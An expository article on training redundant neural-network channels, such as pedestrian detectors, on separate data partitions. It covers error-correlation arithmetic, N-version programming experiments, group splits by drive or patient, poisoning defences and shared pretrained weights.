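# Training redundant neural networks on separate data, and the dependence between their failures that remains

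## Why redundant channels are given separate training data

Redundancy is a standard technique in safety engineering. A redundant system has several components that do the same job, so it keeps working when one fails. Designers of automated vehicles and other safety-critical systems apply this technique to neural networks. Each of the networks that perform the same task in parallel is called a *channel*. For example, a car might have two channels, A and B, that each detect pedestrians in the picture from the front camera. If A misses a child stepping out from behind a van, B may still detect the child, and the car brakes.

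The second detector helps only where it is right and the first is wrong. An exact copy of the first would miss the same child. Developers therefore try to make the channels differ. One easy way is to divide the training images between them, in the hope that networks trained on different images will make different mistakes.

### Combining the channels

The simplest rule lets any one channel trigger the action. The car brakes if A or B reports a pedestrian, so it misses a pedestrian only when both do. But it also brakes falsely whenever either detector misclassifies something, such as a shadow, as a pedestrian. A majority vote needs at least three channels and acts on what most of them report, so it ignores a detection made by only one channel, whether false or correct. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated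 Driving Performance?*, treat both rules as cases of a k-out-of-n system, which works as long as at least k of its n channels do. The choice of k sets the balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms.

No voting rule can produce a correct output when every channel is wrong. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured this limit with up to five object detectors of different designs, all given the same images from a driving simulator. One detector alone was right on 0.81 of the objects in an average image, with falsely reported objects counted as errors. With five detectors, at least one was right on 0.96 of the objects, while all five were right on only 0.63. Every voting rule therefore scores between 0.63 and 0.96.

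### The arithmetic of failing together

To compare two channels, a tester runs both on the same inputs and records a *failure indicator* for each, which is 1 if the channel was wrong on that input and 0 if it was right. A *coincident failure* is an input on which two or more channels are wrong. Some coincident failures happen by chance. Others have a *common cause*, a single condition that makes several channels fail together, such as low sun that overexposes the camera image or a type of wheelchair that appears in neither channel's training images.

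The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how closely the two columns of ones and zeros move together. It is the Pearson correlation between the two failure indicators over the same test inputs. It equals 1 when the channels fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 when their failures are independent. (For most variables zero correlation is weaker than independence. For variables that take only two values, the two coincide.)

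Suppose each channel fails with probability p. The probability that both fail is the mean of the product of the two indicators. That mean equals the product of the separate means, p², plus the covariance, and the covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

Now let each detector miss one pedestrian in 10,000, so that p = 0.0001.

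| ρ | P(both fail) | Both miss about one pedestrian in | Gain over a single channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000,000 | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁶ | 990,000 | 99 times |
| 0.6 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16,700 | 1.7 times |

Here a correlation of 0.01 removes 99% of the gain, though it would be negligible in most fields. Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that B fails once A has failed, which is p + ρ(1−p). For rare failures this is close to ρ, so ρ is roughly the share of A's misses that B repeats. The correlation is harmless only if it is about as small as p.

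The difference matters most to anyone who has to prove that a system is safe. On their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly demonstrating better-than-human driving would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent channels would reduce that to about 52 million, because each channel could meet a much laxer target. At a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the figure rises to 37 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to the table's value of 0.6 between networks trained on separate halves of small image datasets. Those networks were wrong on a tenth to a third of their inputs, so it would be rash to assume the same value for a detector that fails once in 10,000. Still, the result shows that a correlation far above 0.01 is a realistic possibility.

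### N-version programming and the Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced this problem first. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming. N teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, the N programs run in parallel, and the system takes the majority output. If the programs fail independently, the system's failure probability falls roughly as the Nth power of a single program's. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes how builders of railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection took up the idea. Some used a fail-safe pair instead of a vote. In a Swedish railway system, for example, the signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

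Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

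Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently (derived from the reported test statistic, z = 100.51). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students were told not to discuss the project, but programs from both universities shared faults. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when numerical precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. One explanation that Knight and Leveson offer, which isn't specific to human programmers, is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make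 mistakes in the same places.

The result was contested. Critics objected to the use of students in place of professional developers, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that some of those critics had misdescribed their work. Bishop raises a more technical doubt. The missile specification joins many conditions with a logical OR, which hides an error in one condition unless all the others are false. Hidden errors in different programs then tend to surface on the same inputs, and by his analysis this could multiply coincident failures ten or a hundred times, so the task may be close to a worst case. I find that a fair objection to the size of the effect

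, but it does not restore independence. In a NASA experiment on inertial measurement, a task with little room for such masking, a majority vote of three programs still failed, on average, a quarter as often as a single program.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Among 48 programs they counted 429 coincident failures, against 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. When they took the majority output of every possible group of three, the mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Redundancy can therefore reduce failures even when they are not independent. The gain came mostly from outvoting a few very bad programs, the worst of which failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, close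 to the full count of coincident failures, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent.

### Why the training set and not the starting weights

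A second neural network costs far less than a second team of programmers, because a developer can change the starting weights, the architecture, the input encoding or the training set and train again. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, applied N-version programming to neural networks and argued that, of these changes, varying the training set is the most likely to make the networks fail on different inputs.

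They start from the fact that a training set only partly specifies the desired function. Many functions fit all the examples but differ on other inputs, and a trained network amounts to a guess at one of them. The guess depends mainly on the examples. Different starting weights may change how long training takes or whether it succeeds, but networks that fit the same examples will probably arrive at the same function and fail on the same new inputs. In their diesel engine experiment, the failures of networks that differed only in starting weights correlated at 0.93 to 0.99.

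Later results support the ranking, though the differences are smaller. On handwritten letters, Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of ρ = 0.71 between two networks that shared their training data. Changing the architecture or initialisation method hardly affected it. Training the networks on separate halves of the data reduced it the most, to 0.58, but more than half of the correlation remained.

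Sharkey and Sharkey had expected problems with plain random sampling. Networks trained on two random samples from one master dataset can learn the same function, since the sampling does nothing to make them differ. Small samples also make each network less accurate, and channels that err more often have more chances to err together.

### The split between channels and the split between training and test data

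Developers usually make separate training sets with a random split. They shuffle the items and divide them into *partitions*, which are parts of a dataset that have no items in common and each train one channel. With 100,000 images and two channels, A and B get 50,000 each. Bootstrapping and cross-validation, two other common ways to vary a training set, draw overlapping samples.

Almost every machine-learning project already separates training data from test data, because a network that trained on a test image may reproduce the answer from memory, making p look smaller than it is. A project with redundant channels also needs to split the training data between the channels, so that the networks differ and ρ falls. Sharkey and Sharkey, for example, cut their data into nine training sets of 150 examples with no overlap, and kept two further sets, of 314 and 100 examples, for testing.

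The training data is split between channels A and B, but both must be tested on the same images, because a coincident failure can only occur on an input that both receive. Neither channel may have trained on any of the test images, so A's partition cannot be used for testing, even though B has never seen it. A would score almost perfectly on the images it had trained on, and the count of coincident failures would be close to zero even if the two channels often failed together on new images.

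*Leakage* is the presence of the same or nearly the same content on both sides of a split. It makes a channel look better than it is when it occurs between training and test data, whereas leakage between the channels' partitions makes the channels more alike. A team can't detect this similarity by checking only each channel's test accuracy.

Before shuffling the data, the developer decides what the channels must not share, which may be single frames, whole drives, or the pretrained weights they start from. The developer then searches for *near-duplicates*, items that show almost the same content, such as consecutive video frames. This is done before training because correcting for a duplicate found afterwards requires training again. Next, the developer trains the channels and measures ρ on the common test set. If ρ is well above zero, the next possible cause to check is bias in how the data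 were gathered, which affects every partition. Reshuffling the same dataset cannot remove that bias, so the developer may have to use data from other fleets, regions or sensors. The developer claims independence last, when the claim can be stated in terms of the measurements.

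## What separate samples make independent and what they leave in common

Even if a developer could split the data perfectly, so that channels A and B learned from unrelated samples of the same kind of images, the channels would probably still fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Some images are hard for any network that learns from such data. A short calculation separates the dependence that the split removes from the dependence that remains. It adapts Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model for independently written programs, one of many approaches covered in the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014).

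### The effect of a perfect split

Let D be a training sample, for example 50,000 street images, and let θ(x,D) be the probability that a network fails on input x after training on D. This probability can be strictly between 0 and 1 because training also depends on a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. The *difficulty* of the input, θ(x), is the average of θ(x,D) over all the samples the developer could have drawn.

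Suppose, as a simplification, that a network recognises a picture of a person on a mobility scooter only if its training sample contained at least one scooter. If a sample of 50,000 images contains one scooter on average, about 37% of samples contain none. θ(x,D) is 1 for those samples and 0 for the others, so the difficulty θ(x) is about 0.37.

Two channels trained on the same sample D with different seeds fail independently given D. Each fails on x with probability θ(x,D), so both fail with probability θ(x,D)². Both miss the scooter whenever D contains no scooters, which happens with probability 0.37. If each channel has its own sample, both miss it only when neither sample contains a scooter, so the probability falls to 0.37², or about 0.14.

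Write E[…] for the average over all inputs and samples. Then

Same sample: P(both fail) = E[θ(x,D)²]

Separate samples: P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²]

The variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. For a single input, the gap between the two expressions is therefore the variance of θ(x,D) as D changes. Averaged over the inputs, this variance is all that a perfect split removes. The same rule, applied to θ(x) as x changes, breaks up what is left:

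E[θ(x)²] = p² + Var[θ(x)]

Here p² is the probability that independence predicts, and Var[θ(x)] measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. Setting this equal to the earlier formula, p² + ρp(1−p), gives the error correlation after a perfect split:

ρ = Var[θ(x)] / p(1−p)

A variance cannot be negative, so separate samples of the same kind of data cannot, on average, do better than independence. They reach it only if every input is equally difficult. (These are averages over all the pairs of channels that a developer might train. A particular pair can do better or worse, so a team still has to measure its own.)

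### A worked example

Suppose 1% of inputs, perhaps pedestrians in dark clothes at night, have a difficulty of 0.9, and the remaining 99% have a difficulty of 0.001. A single channel then fails with probability

p = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999

and two channels with perfectly separate samples both fail with probability

0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0081

If the two channels failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be about 0.0001. Here it is 0.0081, so the correlation between their failures is (0.0081 − 0.0001) / (0.00999 × 0.99001), or about 0.81. One channel fails on about one input in 100 and both fail on about one in 123, so adding the second channel prevents only 19% of the failures.

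If every input had a difficulty of 0.00999 instead, each channel would be as accurate as before, but both would fail together on only about one input in 10,000. Testing each channel alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

Even the drop in correlation to 0.81 may have little to do with the split. If the seed made no difference, two channels trained on the same sample would be identical and their correlation would be 1, so the split would have reduced it by 0.19. The more difference the seed makes, the less of that reduction is due to the split, because the channels would have differed without it.

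Adding channels helps slowly. With n of them, the probability that all fail is E[θ(x)ⁿ].

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0081 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0073 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0035 |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the networks stay equally accurate as the partitions get smaller. A majority vote gains even less. On the hard inputs, at least two of three channels fail with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972, which is higher than a single channel's 0.9. The vote corrects nearly all the errors on easy inputs, but those errors were already rare, and the overall failure probability only falls from 0.00999 to 0.0097.

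### The cost of smaller samples

The calculation so far compares channels trained on samples of equal size. A developer with 100,000 images instead has to choose between training both channels on all of them and giving each channel half.

The full dataset contains two scooters on average, and the probability that it contains none is 0.14. Two channels trained on all the data therefore both miss the scooter with probability 0.14. Two channels trained on separate halves both miss it with the same probability, because in either case the pair fails only if the full dataset contains no scooters. Splitting the data does not make the pair more reliable here, and it raises each channel's own probability of a miss from 0.14 to 0.37.

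A mislabelled image can cause errors in both channels if both train on all the data, but in only one if the data is split between them. Real networks are less clear-cut than the scooter example, but I still expect a split to limit the harm from bad data better than it makes up for missing data.

### The assumptions, and the faults on each side

The derivation assumes that the two samples are drawn independently. A random split achieves this if the team collected the items independently of one another. Video frames violate the assumption, because a frame in A's partition may have a near-duplicate in B's. The two channels' values of θ(x,D) then vary together, and their covariance, averaged over the inputs, adds to the probability that both fail. If every item had an exact copy in the other partition, this covariance would equal the whole variance that the split was meant to remove.

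The channels must also share nothing else that varies from one training run to the next, such as the seed or a set of pretrained weights. Finally, a single θ(x) describes both channels only if they have the same design and training procedure. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams develop by different methods. For channels with different difficulties θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), the probability that both fail becomes

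p_A p_B + Cov[θ_A(x), θ_B(x)]

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Both networks then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Splitting one dataset cannot produce this effect, but giving the networks different sensors might.

Difficulty also depends on where the samples come from. If a company recorded all its images in one city in summer, snow is difficult for every network trained on them, however the developer divides the images. A second company that recorded in Norway would have a different θ(x) for the same snowy street.

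| Fault | Channels affected after a perfect split |
|---|---|
| One mislabelled or corrupted image | One |
| By chance, too many red coats among one channel's pedestrians | One |
| Darkness, distance or an object that hides the pedestrian | Both |
| A labelling rule that does not count people on scooters as pedestrians | Both |
| A background that accompanies pedestrians throughout the data | Both |
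| A condition absent from all the data | Both |

Two lines of research test this division. One partitions the training data to limit the effect of corrupted data, and the other looks for inputs that fool networks trained on separate data.

### Containing corrupted data with Deep Partition Aggregation

In a *poisoning attack*, someone tampers with training data so that the network misclassifies certain inputs. To limit the damage, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains one network on each of k separate partitions of the data and outputs the class with the most votes.

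A *hash function*, a fixed rule that turns an image into a number, decides which partition each image joins. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the partition number. An image's partition therefore depends only on its own content, so the other images stay where they were if an attacker inserts or deletes one. An ordinary shuffle would not ensure this.

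Inserting or deleting a training example changes one partition and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. The output is therefore safe against up to half the lead in changes, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Suppose 50 networks classify a traffic sign, and 35 vote for a limit of 30 km/h, 12 for 50 km/h and 3 for other signs. The lead is 23, so 11 insertions or deletions could not have changed the result. Altering a training image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its new pixel values may put it in a different partition.

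The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the images, but only if nothing else connects the partitions. The code that Levine and Feizi adapted scaled the pixel values using constants from the entire training set, so they recalculated the constants for each partition. They also fixed the order of the images and the random seed, so that an unchanged partition always yields the same network. They gave each partition its own seed, which made the networks' outputs less correlated and the vote more accurate.

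They tested the method on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both classified correctly and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images in each, about | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
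|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The number of changes tolerated cannot exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many partitions, but each network then has fewer images to learn from. On MNIST, using many partitions is worthwhile because a network can learn a good deal from a few dozen digits. On the other two datasets, adding partitions beyond 50 reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee.

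The same figures also show how much dependence remained after partitioning. If the 50 traffic-sign networks failed independently, each with an accuracy of 73.9%, at least 26 of them would be right on more than 99.9% of the signs, which is enough to win any vote. The actual vote was right on only 89.2%, so the wrong class won or tied on about a tenth of the signs, although no two networks had shared a training image. Uneven difficulty among the signs would produce this pattern.

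Levine and Feizi recovered much of the accuracy with a variant that partitions only the labels. All the networks use image features learned from the complete set of unlabelled images. With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, the vote's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 90.9%. However, the guarantee covers only changed labels, because a tampered image could affect the features that every network uses.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later extended the basic design. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argued that, if its conjecture holds, the method comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, given the most data-efficient learner. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection extends to backdoors, in which the attacker also adds a trigger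 pattern to the test image, as long as the trigger does not work without poisoned training data.

A car might have two channels, trained on separate partitions of a dataset, either of which can trigger the brakes. If both channels would have detected a pedestrian, inserting one training image cannot make the car miss that pedestrian, because the image reaches only one channel. The image could still cause a false alarm. A fault throughout the dataset, such as a wrong labelling rule, reaches both partitions, so no such guarantee covers it.

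### Adversarial inputs that fool networks with separate data

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. If the weaknesses that such examples exploit came from chance features of one training sample, an example made for one network should have little effect on a network trained on different data.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images each. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third network with the same architecture as the first on the other half. They then altered test images just enough to make the first network misclassify all of them, and tested the other two networks on these images. They also ran a test with larger alterations.

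| Alteration (standard deviation of pixel changes) | Errors of the network with the same half | Errors of the network with the other half | Errors of the latter under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just enough to fool the first network (0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Enlarged (0.1) | 98% | 43% | 2.7% |

Training on separate data cut the errors from 98% to 43%, even though the network trained on the other half had the same architecture as the first network and the one trained on the same half did not. But 43% is still far more than the 2.7% that random noise caused. In the other pairings of networks trained on different halves, the enlarged alterations caused errors on 22%, 27% and 50% of the images.

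Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained models on five separate MNIST subsets of 10,000 images. At least 49% of the examples made to fool one deep network also fooled each of the others. For logistic regression, a much simpler model that assigns one weight to each pixel for each class, the figure was above 94%. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrates the reason with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets to distinguish 3s from 7s. Their weights look much alike because 3s and 7s differ in roughly the same pixels in any large sample.

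Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that images contain *non-robust features*, faint patterns that help to predict the class but that a small alteration can reverse. On this account, networks trained on separate samples learn similar patterns because the patterns are common to that kind of data, so an alteration that reverses them fools both networks.

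To show that the patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a network classified it as another class, chosen at random, and then relabelled the image to match. To a person, nearly every label now looked wrong. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also noted that adversarial examples may have other causes.

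Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features taken from networks trained with labels are largely useless for *self-supervised* training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. The features would be shortcuts tied to training with labels, and two channels trained that way could still learn the same ones.

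Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, put more weight on how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*, so activating one feature slightly disturbs others. An attacker can combine many small disturbances into an error. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used this idea to explain why two networks share weaknesses. When they trained networks with different seeds on artificial data whose input features varied independently, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one worked on another.

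Stevinson and colleagues varied the seeds and the correlations but not how the data was partitioned. A random split leaves the correlations almost unchanged in both halves, so the channels should still share weaknesses under their explanation too. The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial examples drop the non-robust features and so have fewer features to pack together.

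These transfer rates do not estimate ρ for ordinary driving, because an attacker searches for inputs that a camera would almost never record by chance. They do show that networks can share weaknesses even when they have no training images in common. Channels may also share more than training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors also depended on whether they had the same underlying architecture and pretraining.

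## Deciding what to keep apart, from single frames to pretrained weights

Driving datasets come from video. A camera that records ten frames a second will record 100 almost identical frames while the car waits ten seconds at a red light. If a developer shuffles single frames before splitting the data, some of these will go into A's partition and some into B's, so both channels will learn from the same scene.

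To avoid this, the developer can use a *group split*, sorting the frames into groups, such as one for each drive, and assigning each whole group to one channel. The kind of group used is the split's unit. For driving data, the unit can be a frame, a sequence (a continuous clip of perhaps 20 seconds), a drive, a place or a vehicle. In medical imaging, it can be an image, a patient or a hospital.

### Why shuffling single frames fails

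Take a group of k near-identical frames and let a coin toss send each one to A or B. All k go to A with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and all k go to B with the same probability. The group therefore lands in both partitions with probability

1 − 2 × 2⁻ᵏ = 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ

This is 50% for a pair, 94% for five frames and 99.8% for ten, which is one second of video at ten frames a second. The formula also gives the share of B's frames that have a near-duplicate in A, because a frame in B has no near-duplicate in A only if the other k − 1 frames in its group also went to B, which happens with probability 2¹⁻ᵏ.

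Two partitions of 50,000 frames are then nearly two copies of one sample. Suppose the dataset contains a single person on a mobility scooter, in a clip of ten frames. Both channels will almost certainly train on that person, which helps if the labels are right. But if the labeller missed the scooter throughout the clip, both channels train on the mistake. A split by sequence would have confined the mistake to one channel.

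Levine and Feizi's guarantee against corrupted data has the same weakness, since it is measured in altered images. Ten frames of a corrupted clip count as ten insertions and can end up in ten partitions. Hashing the clip's identifier instead of the pixel values sends the whole clip to one partition, where it can change only one vote.

A group split depends on correct group labels. Two cars in a convoy film the same scene, but their recordings count as two drives, so the developer still has to search for near-duplicates.

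### Drives that pass through the same places

A split by sequence or drive keeps consecutive frames together, but cars return to the same streets. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), Lilja and colleagues measured how often this happens in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets of 1,000 short driving sequences each. nuScenes covers about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 covers 17 km² in six US cities. Lilja and colleagues compared the official training, validation and test splits, which keep every sequence whole, with new splits that draw each set from separate areas.

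| Dataset | Split | Validation samples within 5 m of a training sample | Test samples within 5 m of a training sample | Score of MapTRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | By sequence | 79.4% | 85.5% | 72.7 |
| nuScenes | By place | 0.9% | 1.1% | 26.2 |
| Argoverse 2 | By sequence | 45.0% | 41.9% | 65.3 |
| Argoverse 2 | By place | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.2 |

MapTRv2 is a network that maps the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around a car from its camera images. Its mean average precision on the nuScenes dataset fell by almost two thirds when it was tested on streets that were not in its training data.

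Much of the earlier score seems to have come from memorization. A related network, trained on the official split, drew a side road that none of the cameras could see. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its validation score rose by up to 24.9 points under the official split, but by no more than 0.7 points under the split by place.

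Mapping depends on places more than most tasks do, because road edges stay in place while pedestrians move. Lilja and colleagues accept that the official splits allow a fair test of object detection, so a pedestrian detector would probably lose less performance than MapTRv2. They also measured leakage between training and test data, not between two channels. Still, a developer who divides nuScenes by drive should expect both channels to train on many of the same streets. If a life-size poster of a person hangs at a bus stop, both channels may learn to ignore people who stand there.

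The developer should also set aside whole places for the common test set before dividing the rest between the channels, unless the car will drive only on streets in the training data.

A split by place is harder to make than a split by drive. Lilja and colleagues drew the areas by hand so that each set had a similar mix of neighbourhoods. A border between areas can cut through a drive, leaving the same weather and the same car ahead on both sides. To separate both drives and places, the developer has to assign any two drives that pass through the same place to the same channel. If drive 1 shares a junction with drive 2, and drive 2 shares a bridge with drive 3, all three must go together. In a small area, such chains can link nearly the whole dataset. The developer then has to cut some drives at a border and perhaps discard the frames near it. In Lilja and colleagues' split of nuScenes, removing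 the frames near the borders made a negligible difference to the scores.

### Patients instead of drives

A brain MRI scan is a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices look alike. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish 100 people with Alzheimer's disease from 100 healthy people. When they split the data by slice, so that one person's slices could appear in both training and test data, the image network VGG16 classified about 97% of the test slices correctly. Its accuracy was 66% when they split the data by person.

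They then gave each person a random label, which left nothing medical to learn. Accuracy fell to about 50% under the split by person, no better than guessing, but was still about 95% under the split by slice. The networks had evidently learned to recognise individuals and recall their labels. Smaller datasets made the problem worse. With 34 people and the true labels, VGG16 reached 99% under the split by slice and 54% under the split by person.

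The random labels show how redundant channels could come to share an error. If a hospital records the wrong diagnosis for a patient, a network can learn it from one slice and repeat it on another slice of the same brain. Splitting the data by slice would put that wrong diagnosis in both channels' training data.

Splits of this kind are not rare. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 31% of its studies used slices or patches of images, and few of those that trained convolutional networks on them reported splitting the data by patient. The same problem arises with EEG recordings. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* describes a network that classified short EEG segments for Alzheimer's disease with 99.8% accuracy when the data were split without regard to which person each segment came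 from.

Developers often enlarge a training set by adding altered copies of their images, such as crops or mirror images. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same image can end up in both partitions. Another review, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, advises keeping all versions of an image in the same partition and checking for leakage by patient, visit, image, segment, site and time.

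### What a coarser unit costs

Splitting the data by a coarser unit, such as a drive instead of a frame, leaves fewer groups to divide. The calculation for a perfect split assumed that the items in a sample were independent draws, and 100 frames from one drive provide far less information than 100 independent draws.

In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much more closely two networks' results on brain tumour scans correlate when the networks share pretrained weights. Their test data had 3,365 slices from 146 patients. When they treated every slice as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in correlation was 0.327 to 0.353. When they kept each patient's slices together, it was 0.296 to 0.388, about three and a half times as wide.

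With fewer groups to assign, the partitions also become less balanced. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 drives of 100 frames each, and it snowed during four of them. If the developer shuffles individual frames, each channel gets about 200 snowy frames. If a coin toss assigns each whole drive, all four snowy drives go to the same channel with probability 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. The other channel may then fail in snow, leaving the car with only one working detector.

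The developer can reduce the imbalance by sorting the groups by weather, time of day and type of road, then dividing each kind evenly between the partitions. This is difficult when the groups are few and unequal in size. Boston supplies 55% of the samples in nuScenes, and Miami and Pittsburgh supply about 35% each in Argoverse 2. Giving Boston to A and Singapore to B would produce partitions of similar size, but traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore, so each channel would learn only right-hand or only left-hand traffic.

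Balanced partitions, which have the same mix of conditions, tend to make the same inputs difficult for both channels. I would still balance the conditions that the car has to handle, because a channel that has never trained on snow is a poor backup in winter.

The unit used to split the data should match the faults that the developer wants to confine to one channel. A split by frame is enough for isolated labelling errors. A lens that was dirty for a whole drive requires a split by drive, and a camera mounted at the wrong angle requires a split by vehicle.

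### Pretrained weights that both channels share

Even if the street images are split perfectly, both channels can still have a common origin. Many vision networks start from *pretrained weights*, which come from training a network on a large general dataset, often ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. The developer then *fine-tunes* the network by training it further on the street images. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, while fixed-feature training freezes the pretrained part and trains only a new final layer.

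If A and B start from the same file, the developer has split the street images but not the photographs that shaped both networks. Let W be the pretrained weights, and let θ(x,W) be the probability that a channel fails on input x after fine-tuning from W on its own sample. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, compare two channels that share W with two that start from independently trained weights:

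Same weights: P(both fail on x) = E[θ(x,W)²]

Separate weights: P(both fail on x) = (E[θ(x,W)])²

Here E[…] is the average over the pretrained weights the developer might have picked. The first expression exceeds the second by the variance of θ(x,W), just as sharing a training sample added the variance of θ(x,D).

Suppose one in five sets of pretrained weights leads a channel to miss people on scooters with probability 0.9, and the others lead it to miss them with probability 0.05. The average probability of a miss is then 0.22. Two channels that start from separate weights both miss a person on a scooter with probability 0.22², or about 0.05. If they start from the same weights, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05², or about 0.16.

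A team that has already picked one of the bad sets is worse off than this average. Both its channels miss the scooter with probability 0.81, and splitting the street images differently will not change that. Cohen and colleagues point out that rerunning the fine-tuning cannot generally repair a blind spot that comes from shared weights.

### How biases survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, 2022) use a simple linear classifier to explain why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place. Each training step changes the weight on a feature in proportion to the feature's value in the training example. If the feature never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its weight keeps its pretrained value. Two channels whose partitions both lack the feature therefore keep the same inherited weight, however much their images differ in other ways.

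To test this on real networks, Salman and colleagues pretrained them on data with a known bias, fine-tuned them on other data, and checked whether the bias remained. For example, they put a yellow square on some of ImageNet's dog pictures. After fine-tuning on images without squares, they measured how often adding a square turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Bias in the pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Did the bias persist? |
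|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares on some dog pictures | Images without squares | Yes, but less after full fine-tuning |
| Yellow squares on some dog pictures | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Yes with frozen features, no after full fine-tuning |
| People appear with dogs but not with cats | Dogs and cats without people | Yes, with both methods |
| Most of the men are old and most of the women young | Equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age | Yes with frozen features |
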